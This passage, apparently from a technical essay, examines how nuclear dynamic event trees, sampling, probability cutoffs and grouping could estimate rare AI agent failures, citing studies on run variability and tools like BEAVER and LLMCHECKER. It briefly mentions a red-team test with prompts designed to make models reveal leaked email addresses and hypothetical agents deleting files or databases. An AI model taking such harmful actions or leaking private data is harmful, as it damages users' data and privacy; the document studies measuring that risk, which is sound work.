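Even this number is an upper limit, because some histories end early when the tank fails. ENTS therefore sampled at least 1% of the possible histories, and a fast enough simulator could run them all. The failure is also not especially rare, since plain sampling would produce one in about every 185 runs. The tank example shows that ENTS works on a small tree, but not how well it would work on the toy agent's tree, which has 10^20 paths.

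ENTS also records the branches it has not tried, which O'Leary and colleagues call ghost nodes. These mark possible blind spots. The researchers expect the missing histories to carry little risk because the sampler favors likely and serious ones. This is reasonable if the early histories were a good guide to where failures occur, but ENTS may rarely sample a branch that looks harmless at first, even if it leads to failure much later.

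### What adaptive sampling requires

To steer a run toward failure, the software needs some indication of how close the run is to failing. The ideal indicator is the probability that the run will fail given its present state, which mathematicians call the committor function. Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis*, find that the success of their method for industrial systems depends on approximating this function well.

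In the toy agent, the number of deletions so far and the number of steps left determine it exactly. With ten steps to go, the chances of failure are:

| Deletions so far | Chance that the run will fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

Each deletion makes failure much more likely, so a sampler could identify early which runs deserve more attention. In reactors and tanks, temperature, pressure or water level often provides a similar signal, but it may arrive late. O'Leary and colleagues found many tank histories in which the water did not approach its limits until the later steps.

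A sampler that learns the signal from its own results also needs some failures or near-failures to learn from. Core damage occurred in about one in 70 of the Japanese group's plain runs, so examples were easy to find. Zheng and colleagues warn that when failure is very improbable, the original form of their method may find too few failures to fit a proposal. Their adaptive version is meant to reduce this problem by updating the surrogate as runs accumulate.

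The search must also involve few variables. RAVEN's adaptive test had four, and its grid had about 10,000 cells, equivalent to ten divisions per variable. With 20 variables, the same spacing would give 10^20 cells, too many even for a fast surrogate. ENTS needs no grid, but its records help only if it returns to the same nodes. It can do so in the tank because the first node has just seven branches. If nearly every run led to a new node, ENTS would have almost no earlier results to guide its next choice.

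Finally, like an ordinary dynamic event tree, these methods cover only events that the model includes, which is a particular problem for human behavior. In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft paper for the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Siu notes that operators contributed to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima by overriding or restricting safety systems. He calls such actions one of the great challenges for the study of human reliability. Sampling an AI agent, unlike sampling from a model of a crew, can turn up actions that no analyst thought to list.

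## How much do an AI agent's runs branch?

The toy agent chooses from ten actions at each step. A real agent has no fixed list of actions, so an analyst has to run it repeatedly on the same task and count how often it does something different. That count depends heavily on how the analyst defines "different".

### Three levels of counting

Suppose an agent that handles email runs twice on the same task. An analyst can compare the two runs at three levels:

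| Level | The runs differ if | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | any piece of text differs | "Let me search the inbox" or "I'll check the inbox" |
| Tool calls with arguments | the agent calls a different tool or gives it different input | a search for "budget" or for "Q3 budget" |
| Tool names | the agent uses different tools or a different order | search, then send; or search, look up a contact, then send |

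The tree is widest at the token level and narrowest at the level of tool names. But calls to the same tool can differ in important ways. For example, one command may delete a temporary file and another a customer database.

Even GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-token sequences (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

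### Possible paths and likely paths

The number of possible paths is a poor guide to how probability is spread over them, as with the toy agent, where a single path has a probability of about 15%.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this spread with a "branching factor", the effective number of choices a model has at each token. Four equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 4. If one of the four is almost certain, the branching factor is close to 1. The calculation uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

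entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all choices)

branching factor = e^(average entropy per choice)

The same formula applies to the toy agent's actions. Their entropy is −(0.91 × ln 0.91 + 9 × 0.01 × ln 0.01), or about 0.50, which gives a branching factor of about 1.65. Over 20 steps, that makes about 22,000 effective paths, compared with 10^20 possible ones.

Yang, Li and Holtzman found that alignment tuning, the training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably, typically divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the six models they compared had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35.

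These numbers are small, but they multiply with each token. At 1.2 effective choices per token, an action of 100 tokens has about 80 million effective versions. In their main experiments, the researchers also kept only the most likely tokens at each position, up to a total probability of about 90%, so their measurements would miss a failure that starts with an unlikely token.

During a run, the branching factor usually falls as the model writes more text, but it rose when the researchers inserted feedback that invalidated part of the model's plan. The effect was weaker in heavily tuned models. An agent may therefore branch more after something has gone wrong, when an analyst most needs to predict its actions.

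### Repeating the same task

Runs of the same agent almost always diverge early at the token level. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ten per task for each configuration. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one model, the median point of divergence was the fifth token.

That model ran at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens, and at 0 the software should always choose the most likely one. The runs still diverged at 0, though the median moved to token 56. Small rounding differences and the way servers batch requests can change which token ranks first.

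A trivial difference in wording can change the outcome. In one example at temperature 0, two runs had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

But many differences in wording have no effect. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) ran two small models 100 times each on two fixed four-step tasks, a credit-loss calculation and a classification of contract clauses. Successful runs used nearly identical sequences of tools. Yet the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common one ranged from 42% to 91%, mainly because the agents worded their plans differently, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. When Dhage required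 plans in a fixed format, the share rose to 98–100%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, directly measured the gap in consistency between tool names and arguments. Six models ran each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always gave the same response to the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

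Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two sequences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. "Search, send" and "search, look up, send" differ by one insertion, and the longer sequence has three tools, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The similarity of two calls' arguments is the number of arguments they share divided by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two calendar entries with the same title and date but different times share two of four distinct arguments, so they score 0.5.

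The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools but 0.69 for arguments. Final answers matched word for word in less than 5% of comparisons. Depending on the model, ten runs produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tool names. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", increased the variation at both levels.

Yagubyan also found that agents that called tools in a stable order completed more tasks correctly, while variation in arguments had no significant relation to success. This suggests that much of the variation in arguments is harmless in ordinary office work. The finding is weaker evidence about rare failures, where one wrong argument may be enough to cause the failure.

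In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. The agents had three tools, which let them search for documents, retrieve one, and submit an answer. Each model ran ten times on every question at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. Mehta repeated 20 questions at other temperatures and ran the models on 50 coding tasks with an unrestricted command line.

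| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | In five runs at temperature 0 | In five runs at temperature 0.7 | Mean steps per coding run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 27.9 |

So the ten runs usually followed only a few sequences. On this small set of questions, setting the temperature to 0 removed the variation for two of the models but not for the other two.

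Mehta also compared pairs of runs step by step. Pairs of Llama runs took the same action 38% of the time at step 1, 27% at step 2 and 13% at step 3, while pairs of Claude runs agreed 74% of the time at step 2. Llama's rates are surprisingly low for a model with about four distinct sequences. If ten runs follow only four sequences, at least 8 of the 45 possible pairs, or 18%, must match at every step. The step-by-step comparison may therefore count differences, such as the wording of a search, that the sequence count ignores.

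Models answered correctly 82–87% of the time on questions where they followed at most two sequences, compared with 41–65% on questions where they followed four or more. But on 5.5–10% of all questions, each model followed at most two sequences and was usually wrong.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The question-answering runs averaged four to five steps, and the mean for coding ranged from 10.5 to 81.8. More recent models still vary widely. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) counted an average of 12.8 actions per run for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.6 for Claude Opus 5 on 110 coding tasks. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its average from 24.2 actions to 43.4.

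Some tasks are much longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, and the models averaged 262.5 calls per task. The most successful model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 213.5.

Longer runs are more likely to diverge because each step is another chance to do so. Suppose two runs have a 95% chance of choosing the same next action if they have matched so far. The chance that they match throughout is 77% over five steps, 7% over 53 steps, and about 1 in 56,000 over 213 steps. A finding of two or three sequences per ten short runs therefore does not carry over to long ones.

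Li and colleagues also compared how different models worked on the same task. Two models shared only 3% of their exact commands, but 18% when the comparison kept just the program and the script or subcommand it ran. Their overall mixes of programs were much more alike, with a similarity of 0.63, where 1 means identical proportions. These figures compare different models rather than repeated runs of one, but here too the similarity is greater when actions are grouped more broadly.

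The best evidence on repeated runs of newer models comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-5.4-mini ten times per task on household tasks in a text-based world, shopping tasks and tasks involving everyday apps. Mean run lengths ranged from about 10 to 33 steps. In the app tasks, the models used between 173 and 227 different operations, and the number of distinct sequences among a task's ten runs barely predicted whether an agent would complete it. One likely reason is that nearly every run had its own sequence, so the count was close to ten for every task.

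Ma and colleagues instead compared the actions that runs took from equivalent situations, even when these came at different steps. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 took the same action, for a score of 0.44. By the end, all ten runs were taking the same actions.

The expected value of this score is the sum of the squared probabilities of the actions. For the toy agent, it is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01², or about 0.83. File deletion, the one action that matters, contributes only 0.0001 of that, so a measure of agreement barely reflects it.

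### What small samples miss

Ten runs can show an agent's usual behavior but little of its rare behavior. If a path has probability p, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^10. For a path with a probability of 26%, that chance is 5%. After ten runs, an analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence only that a particular unseen path has a probability of at most about 26%. If the path remained unseen after a hundred runs, the limit would fall to about 3%, which is still 30 times the toy agent's failure probability.

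An analyst can also estimate the total probability of all the paths that have not appeared. The share of runs that followed each path is no help, because it gives every unseen path a probability of zero. The Good-Turing estimate solves this problem by using the paths that appeared exactly once:

probability that the next run follows a new path ≈ number of paths seen exactly once / number of runs

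Suppose six of ten runs follow path A, two follow path B, one follows path C and one follows path D. Two paths appeared only once, so the estimated probability that the next run will follow a new path is 2/10, or 20%. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) credits the method largely to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking the Enigma code during World War II. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

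The formula works because any of 11 runs could equally well have come last. The last run follows a new path only if its path appears exactly once among the 11, so the chance of a new path after ten runs is the expected number of paths that appear once among 11, divided by 11. *Forking* (2026) gives the general form of this identity. Using ten runs in the formula instead of 11 makes little difference except in very small samples.

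The runs have to be independent, so an analyst should not apply the formula to successive steps of one run. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives a counterexample in which every item repeats at least once before a new one appears. If an agent similarly tried each command two or three times, almost no command would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero even though the agent kept trying new commands.

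The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical guarantee whose margin of error grows with √(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the number of samples and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With ten runs and 95% confidence, this term is 0.66, which makes the guarantee almost useless. With 10,000 runs it is 0.02, still 20 times the toy agent's failure probability.

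An analyst could know the unseen probability exactly and still not know the probability of failure. After ten runs of the toy agent, the paths that have not appeared have an average total probability of about 87%, because one unusual action at any step creates a new path. If the analyst records only the number of deletions in each run, the counts that have not appeared have an average total probability of about 4%. The true probability of failure is 0.1%, so in both cases most of the unseen probability belongs to harmless runs.

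If the toy agent's file deletion were replaced by a harmless action, such as listing a folder, its branching factor would still be 1.65, two runs would still agree at 83% of their steps, and just as many paths would remain unseen. But its failure probability would fall from 1 in 1,000 to zero. An agent's typical behavior can therefore be well measured and mostly follow a few paths while the probability of its rare failures remains unknown.

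## Does dropping improbable branches work for agents?

Dropping improbable branches works in a reactor tree when those branches have very little total probability. It also limits the size of an agent's tree, but there the dropped branches can account for much of the total probability and are likely to include rare failures.

### A limit on the tree's size

Suppose an analyst drops every history with a probability below a cutoff ε. After any given number of steps, the possible histories are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Each remaining history has a probability of at least ε, so the tree keeps at most 1/ε histories at each step. With a cutoff of one in a million, that is at most a million histories.

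This limit does not depend on the number of choices, so it is the same for an agent with ten actions as for one that writes free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it for text in *BEAVER*. Their program of the same name calculates how likely a language model is to give an unacceptable response.

However, the cutoff does not limit the total probability lost. Consider an agent that chooses among ten actions with equal probability at each step. After six steps it has a million possible histories, each with a probability of one in a million, and the tree keeps them all. After the seventh step each history has a probability of one in 10 million, and the tree drops them all.

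An analyst who adds up the probability of the dropped branches can still put a range on the answer:

failure probability found in the tree ≤ true failure probability ≤ failure probability found in the tree + lost probability

The lower limit holds because every failing path in the tree is a real path with its original probability. The upper limit assumes that every dropped branch fails, the same worst case as for a reactor tree. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prove this result for models that write one token at a time. They warn that finding no violations in the tree does not prove that there are none.

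To show that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, an analyst therefore needs a lost probability below 0.001.

### The toy agent under a cutoff

The probability of a path in the toy agent's tree depends only on how many unusual actions it contains. With a cutoff of one in a million, the tree keeps complete paths with up to two:

| Unusual actions in the path | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Total probability | Kept? |
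|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes |
| 1 | 180 | 0.0017 | 0.30 | yes |
| 2 | 15,390 | 0.000018 | 0.28 | yes |
| 3 or more | about 10^20 | at most 0.0000002 | 0.27 | no |

The cutoff reduces 10^20 paths to 15,571, which hold 73% of the probability. But every failing path includes three file deletions, each an unusual action, so the cutoff drops them all. The true failure probability is 0.0010, but the analyst finds no failures and can conclude only that it is between 0 and 0.27.

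Scaling up the result to account for the missing 27% would not help, because the kept paths never fail, while the dropped paths fail about 0.4% of the time. Any failure that requires several unusual actions creates the same problem, because those actions make its path improbable.

A lower cutoff finds some of the failures, but the tree grows quickly:

| Cutoff | Complete paths kept | Lost probability | Failure probability found | Upper limit |
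|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 15,571 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 10^−7 | 846,631 | 0.099 | 0.00023 | 0.10 |
| 10^−9 | 33 million | 0.029 | 0.00058 | 0.030 |
| 10^−11 | 948 million | 0.0068 | 0.00084 | 0.0076 |

At a cutoff of 10^−7, the tree contains all 1,140 of the most likely failing paths, but they account for only 23% of the failure probability. Most failing runs also include at least one unusual action that is not a deletion, which makes their paths even less probable. With nearly a billion paths, the upper limit on the failure probability is still more than seven times the true value.

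### Longer runs lose more

A fixed cutoff becomes less useful as runs get longer, because each uncertain choice lowers the probability of the path. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains that, for long sequences of independent choices, nearly all the probability belongs to "typical" sequences, which all have roughly the same tiny probability. The few most probable sequences hold a vanishing share. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) derives a similar result for long texts from language models.

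In the notation used earlier for the branching factor, the probability of a typical path is about

e^(−average entropy per choice × number of choices)

The toy agent's entropy is 0.50 per step, so a typical path falls below one in a million after about 28 steps. One model's coding runs average 53 steps. If the toy agent took that many steps instead of 20, a cutoff of one in a million would keep 478 paths, which together have 4% of the probability. The true failure probability would be about 0.016, but the tree would contain no failures, and its upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.96.

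The problem is worse if the tree branches at every token. With 1.2 effective choices per token, the probability of a typical text falls below one in a million after about 76 tokens, so a branch could fall below the cutoff before the agent finished its first action.

An analyst could instead keep a fixed share of the probability at each step, but the losses compound. If the analyst keeps 99% at each step, the tree holds 0.99^53, or 59%, of the probability after 53 steps and 12% after 213 steps. To keep the total loss below 0.001 over 53 steps, the analyst could drop only about 0.002% at each step.

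### Trees built from real language models

LLMCHECKER, the program presented in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), limits the branching at each step in this way. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a chosen maximum. It groups the remaining tokens into a single branch that it does not follow.

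The method takes advantage of how language models concentrate probability on a few tokens. In Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average across 153 prompts.

In one test, LLMCHECKER began with the text "The player won because" and examined the next five tokens for words associated with men or women. At each step, it kept the most likely tokens until they made up 80% of the probability or there were 15 of them. For the model Mistral-7B, the tree had 255,085 states, most of them different pieces of text. Generating the tree took more than six hours, and checking it took almost seven more. The calculated probability of a male association was 3.65%.

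With these settings, keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only 33% (0.8^5) of the total. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same rule, points out that even this guarantee fails if the program reaches its maximum number of tokens before it reaches 80%. If the tree held only 33% of the probability, the true answer could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. The actual coverage may be better, because the last token added often takes the total past 80%.

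A smaller test with Gemma-2B used a tree that covered two tokens and kept 90% of the probability at each step. Raising the maximum from nine tokens to 32,000 increased the tree from 499 states to 9,637 and the calculated probability from 0.4% to 0.5%. The extra tokens were individually improbable, but together they accounted for about a fifth of the higher figure.

Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" and recalculated the probability of a male association. The probability was much higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". Changing a single word of the input can therefore change branch probabilities, even when the meaning is similar. A reactor analyst can often use the same failure data for a valve in many histories, but an agent's next action may depend on the exact wording of an email or a search result, so its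 analyst has to recalculate the probabilities for each history.

BEAVER uses a cutoff on the probability of the whole text, as a nuclear analyst would. It always extends the most likely unfinished response and stops when every unfinished response has a probability at or below the cutoff. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploring the tree reaches the same cutoff with fewer evaluations of the model. The number of evaluations needed depends on how the model spreads its probability across responses.

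They measured that work with Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 prompts for each of two tasks. In one task, the model continued computer code, and a program checked what it wrote for known security flaws. In the other, it completed sentences, and a classifier checked its completions for toxic language. Responses were at most 32 tokens long.

| Cutoff | Code: model evaluations per prompt | Code: lost probability | Sentences: model evaluations per prompt | Sentences: lost probability |
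|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 219 | 0.39 | 82 | 0.27 |
| 10^−3 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 561 | 0.22 |
| 10^−4 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 4,068 | 0.18 |

Each tenfold reduction in the cutoff took five to seven times as much computing but removed only a modest part of the lost probability. If the trend for code continued, getting the lost probability below 0.001 would take about 11 more tenfold reductions. At five times the computing for each, they would take nearly 50 million times as much computing in total. These responses were also shorter than many single actions by an agent.

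Much of the lost probability may come from different ways of writing the same thing. Wadhwa and colleagues separately tested models that reason in writing before they answer. In 301 cases, one model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, but for only one of those cases could BEAVER confirm that the answer would be safe at least 90% of the time. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and most of those wordings were individually below the probability cutoff.

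### Where cutoffs work

Cutoffs work much better when the model nearly always makes the same choices. Spieker and colleagues tested models that plan the steps for manufacturing a part, in sequences of up to 20 tokens. They dropped tokens with a probability below 0.5% and paths with a probability below one in 10,000. A model trained on 1% of the available data spread its probability over many plans, and the cutoffs removed 86% of that probability. They removed only 2.6% for a model trained on 70% of the data, which nearly always wrote the same plan.

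They also tried extending the most probable dropped branches. After five rounds, the median lost probability fell only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the model trained on 1% of the data, and from 0.048 to 0.035 for a model trained on 30%. Extending branches therefore helped most where the tree was already fairly complete. Even for the most predictable model, about 0.019 of the probability was still lost after they lowered both cutoffs to a fiftieth or less of their original values. That loss is small enough to study the model's usual behavior, but it is 19 times the toy agent's failure probability.

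The software that draws the tokens can also make an agent more predictable by excluding unlikely tokens before each draw, as many deployed systems do. With a "top-k" limit of 20, it can choose only among the 20 most likely tokens. With a "top-p" limit of 0.8, it chooses from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least 80%. Either way, it then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The excluded branches have a probability of zero in the deployed system, so the tree can omit them without error.

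Wadhwa and colleagues measured the effect on the same two tasks, with a cutoff of one in 1,000:

| How the software draws tokens | Code: lost probability | Sentences: lost probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's original probabilities | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Always the likeliest token | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results apply only to the settings tested. BEAVER classified a code prompt as risky if the response would be insecure more than 10% of the time. The number of risky prompts fell from 103 with the model's original probabilities to 85 when the software always chose the most likely token. An analyst who tested the model with the most likely tokens and then deployed it with its original probabilities would underestimate the risk. Always choosing the most likely token also does not guarantee identical runs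 in practice, since coding agents' runs still differed at temperature 0.

A cutoff also works well when responses are short and failures are common. In another test, Wadhwa and colleagues used prompts designed to make five models reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. The responses had at most 16 tokens, and the models revealed an address about half the time on average. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 model evaluations per prompt, and the average lost probability was at most 0.043, which is small enough to establish that a failure with a probability of about 0.5 is common.

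BEAVER also identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method, with fewer model evaluations. That method drew responses at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones, so repeated responses gave it no new information. The comparison is only weak evidence about plain sampling, which counts repeats.

Some agents are simple enough to need no cutoff. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested small models as agents in three simple games with three to six possible actions. They fixed the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, so the same prompt always produced the same action. Each prompt described only the current state, so all histories that reached the same state could share a branch.

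The completed models of the games had between 4 and 691 states and lost no probability. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, a player who tries to move in one direction often slips in another. The calculation included every possible slip and gave four of the five agents a 96–98% probability of falling into the water. One agent was too slow for the method and did not finish a stock-trading game within the five-hour limit.

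These agents are more like a reactor than a typical AI agent, because chance enters only through a few known events in the environment. Fixing the seed removes the variation in the agent's own choices, so the calculation cannot measure how often the agent would fail if it sampled its actions.

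## Can open-ended choices be grouped into a few branches?

Much of the probability that a cutoff removes from an agent's tree may belong to different ways of doing the same thing. The analyst can keep that probability by grouping actions or histories that should have the same consequences into one branch. A thousand wordings of a refusal, for example, become a single branch with their combined probability.

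Nuclear analysts have long needed something similar for operators, the least predictable part of a plant, because a person in a control room can also do almost anything.

### A control room crew as three variables

In *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, Acosta and Siu (1993) built a tree for a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks through a broken tube into the steam system. The operators must recognize the accident, isolate the damaged steam generator, and cool and depressurize the reactor. An ordinary event tree reduces this work to questions such as whether the operators depressurized the reactor in time. Acosta and Siu point out that such trees rarely include operators turning off a safety system the plant needs, as happened at Three Mile Island.

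They described the crew by three variables:

| Variable | What it records | How the demonstration treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | What the crew believes is happening | Normal operation, an unidentified disturbance, a tube rupture or a small loss of coolant, plus the status of five safety functions |
| Planned actions | What the crew intends to do next | One of four emergency procedures and a step within it, with 84 steps in all |
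| Quality | How well the crew can work, given stress, workload and coordination | Held constant |

The program could create new branches every 30 seconds of simulated time. A crew might skip a step, stay too long on one, or follow the wrong procedure because it had misdiagnosed the accident. Acosta and Siu had little data on how often crews do these things, so they converted verbal judgments into probabilities, with "very unlikely" as 0.10 and "very very unlikely" as 0.01. The scale has nothing between 0.01 and zero, so it cannot represent a choice that a crew would make once in 10,000 times.

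Even with this simplified crew, the plant and crew could move to about 96 million different states at each time step (128 combinations of working and failed equipment × 324 planning states × 2,304 diagnosis states). But the finished analysis had only about 200 scenarios.

Most of the reduction came from assuming that the crew nearly always followed procedures, the instruments nearly always worked, and equipment could fail only when called on to operate. Acosta and Siu also used probability cutoffs between 5 in a million and 1 in 10,000. They merged two branches only if the equipment and crew states were identical and the reactor pressures and temperatures were within 5 psi and 5°F of each other.

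Acosta and Siu had to include the crew's beliefs in the state because they found that two histories with identical equipment states could end differently, for example when one crew had misdiagnosed the accident. If they had grouped histories by equipment alone, the result would have been much like an ordinary event tree.

Modeling the crew's beliefs also allowed the tree to include harmful acts. In one test where the emergency feedwater system had failed, the probability of a normal recovery was 89% with a working radiation alarm, which helps operators recognize a tube rupture. Without the alarm, it fell to 72%, and the crew had about a 10% chance of turning off high-pressure injection, which supplies water to the reactor. This harmful act followed from a mistaken belief that the analysts had modeled, so they didn't have to draw a separate branch for every foolish thing a crew might do.

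### Crews that follow rules

Later models generate more of the crew's behavior from rules. ADS-IDAC, from the University of Maryland, combines a program that builds dynamic event trees with a model of the crew's thinking. *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Parhizkar, 2022) describes a crew with three types of operator: a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant.

LaChance and colleagues connected this crew model to MELCOR. Every simulated second, MELCOR sends the crew model the readings that operators would see on a control panel. The crew model interprets them, chooses a procedure step or another response, and returns the action to MELCOR, which continues the simulation with the valve or pump in its new state.

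The tree branches on ways of behaving rather than on every possible action. Besides skipped steps and reliance on memory, the branches cover whether the simulated operator follows a procedure or acts on personal knowledge, and whether the operator works quickly or slowly. Other branches cover whether the operator adopts a "mental belief", a rule about the plant that guides later actions. One such rule is to maintain pressure in the steam generator.

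A few branching rules can produce many different histories, because each rule applies in many situations. In *A Predictive Model of Nuclear Power Plant Crew Decision-Making and Performance*, Coyne calibrated and tested ADS-IDAC with performance data from real crews and concluded that relatively few rules could capture a wide range of differences among crews.

That is encouraging for agents that follow a fixed procedure. But reactor crews train for years on the same procedures, which the modelers can read. LaChance and colleagues still had to code those procedures for one type of accident at one plant, and the plant's staff did not review the work. An open-ended agent writes its own plan for each task, so the analyst has no equivalent document to derive the rules from.

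### Searching for harmful acts that nobody asked for

Human reliability analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which someone fails to do what is needed, from errors of commission, in which someone does something harmful. Stopping a safety pump that the reactor still needs is an error of commission. In *Errors of Commission in HRA*, a review of methods for human reliability analysis, He, Andersson and colleagues (2018) note that the set of possible actions behind such errors is "virtually unlimited". They compare two methods that search this set from opposite ends.

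In ATHEANA, a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts start from an accident. They identify the safety functions the plant needs in that accident, then the actions that could defeat them. They look for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human factors that could lead a competent crew to do the wrong thing. An example is a misleading gauge in a situation the crew's training did not cover.

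CESA, developed at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, starts from the actions. Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, listed the key actions operators must take in response to various events at a Swiss plant, then searched for situations in which each would be inappropriate. For example, reducing the flow of cooling water may be correct when the reactor has plenty and dangerous when it only appears to.

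CESA makes the problem finite because the procedures contain a limited number of key actions. Reer and colleagues acknowledge that CESA covers only some types of error. An analyst could apply the same idea to an agent by listing its ordinary operations, such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment, and asking when each would do harm. This would work well for an agent with a few narrow tools, but less well for one with a command line, because that agent can combine basic commands into operations that are not on the list.

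Both methods also depend heavily on expert work. In a 1999 letter, an advisory committee to the NRC called ATHEANA's search for error-forcing contexts "a major effort" that was not suitable for every potentially unsafe act, and asked for a way to screen the acts first. A paper by He and colleagues adds that ATHEANA's probabilities are hard to reproduce, since another group of experts might give very different ones.

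In practice, most analysts do not model these errors in full. In a 2017 survey by He and colleagues, 17 organizations answered a question about errors of commission that operators make after an accident has begun. Four explicitly modeled such errors and their effects on the plant. Seven allowed for them when estimating the probability of human error, but possibly without modeling the consequences, and six left them out.

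### When grouping is exact

Suppose an analyst merges several histories that have reached the same step. The analyst simulates one of them further, as a representative, and gives it the combined probability of the whole group. The resulting estimate of the failure probability is exact if every history in the group has the same probability of later failure. Otherwise, the merger introduces an error:

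error = sum over the group of P(history) × (failure probability of the representative − failure probability of the history)

The toy agent fails after three file deletions. It meets the condition when the analyst groups histories by the number of deletions, because that number and the number of steps left determine its chance of failing.

Four groups are enough at each step: zero, one, two, and three or more deletions. At every step, 1% of the probability in each of the first three groups moves down a row, and the rest stays where it is:

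| Deletions so far | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9900 | 0.9044 | 0.8179 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0914 | 0.1652 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0159 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The last entry is the exact failure probability, 0.0010. The calculation uses at most 80 groups instead of 10^20 paths and loses no probability. A tree with a cutoff needed nearly a billion paths to bound this probability between 0.00084 and 0.0076.

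The wrong groups can do more harm than a cutoff. Suppose the analyst merges the histories with zero deletions and those with one deletion after step 10. The estimated failure probability is 0.0006 if the representative has no deletions and 0.0048 if it has one. Probability lost to a cutoff leaves the total below 1, but after a bad merge the probabilities still add up to 1, so nothing in the finished tree reveals the error.

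The analyst could choose the representative at random, in proportion to the histories' probabilities. The representative would then have no deletions about 91% of the time, and the average estimate over many repetitions would be the correct value, 0.0010. But each calculation would give either 0.0006 or 0.0048, so the analyst would have to repeat it many times, which is a form of sampling.

Grouping can also discard a distinction needed to calculate the failure probability. If the analyst merges file deletion with the other eight unusual actions and counts only how many unusual actions the agent takes, four groups are again enough, but they give only the probability of three or more unusual actions, which is 0.27. The failure probability could be anything from zero to 0.27, the same range that a cutoff of one in a million produced.

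To group histories into branches, the analyst has to know which ones are equally likely to fail before knowing how likely they are to fail. The analyst can work this out from the toy agent's rules. It is difficult to do for a real agent because any detail of the history that the analyst ignores might affect the agent's next action.

### Merging an agent's runs into a graph

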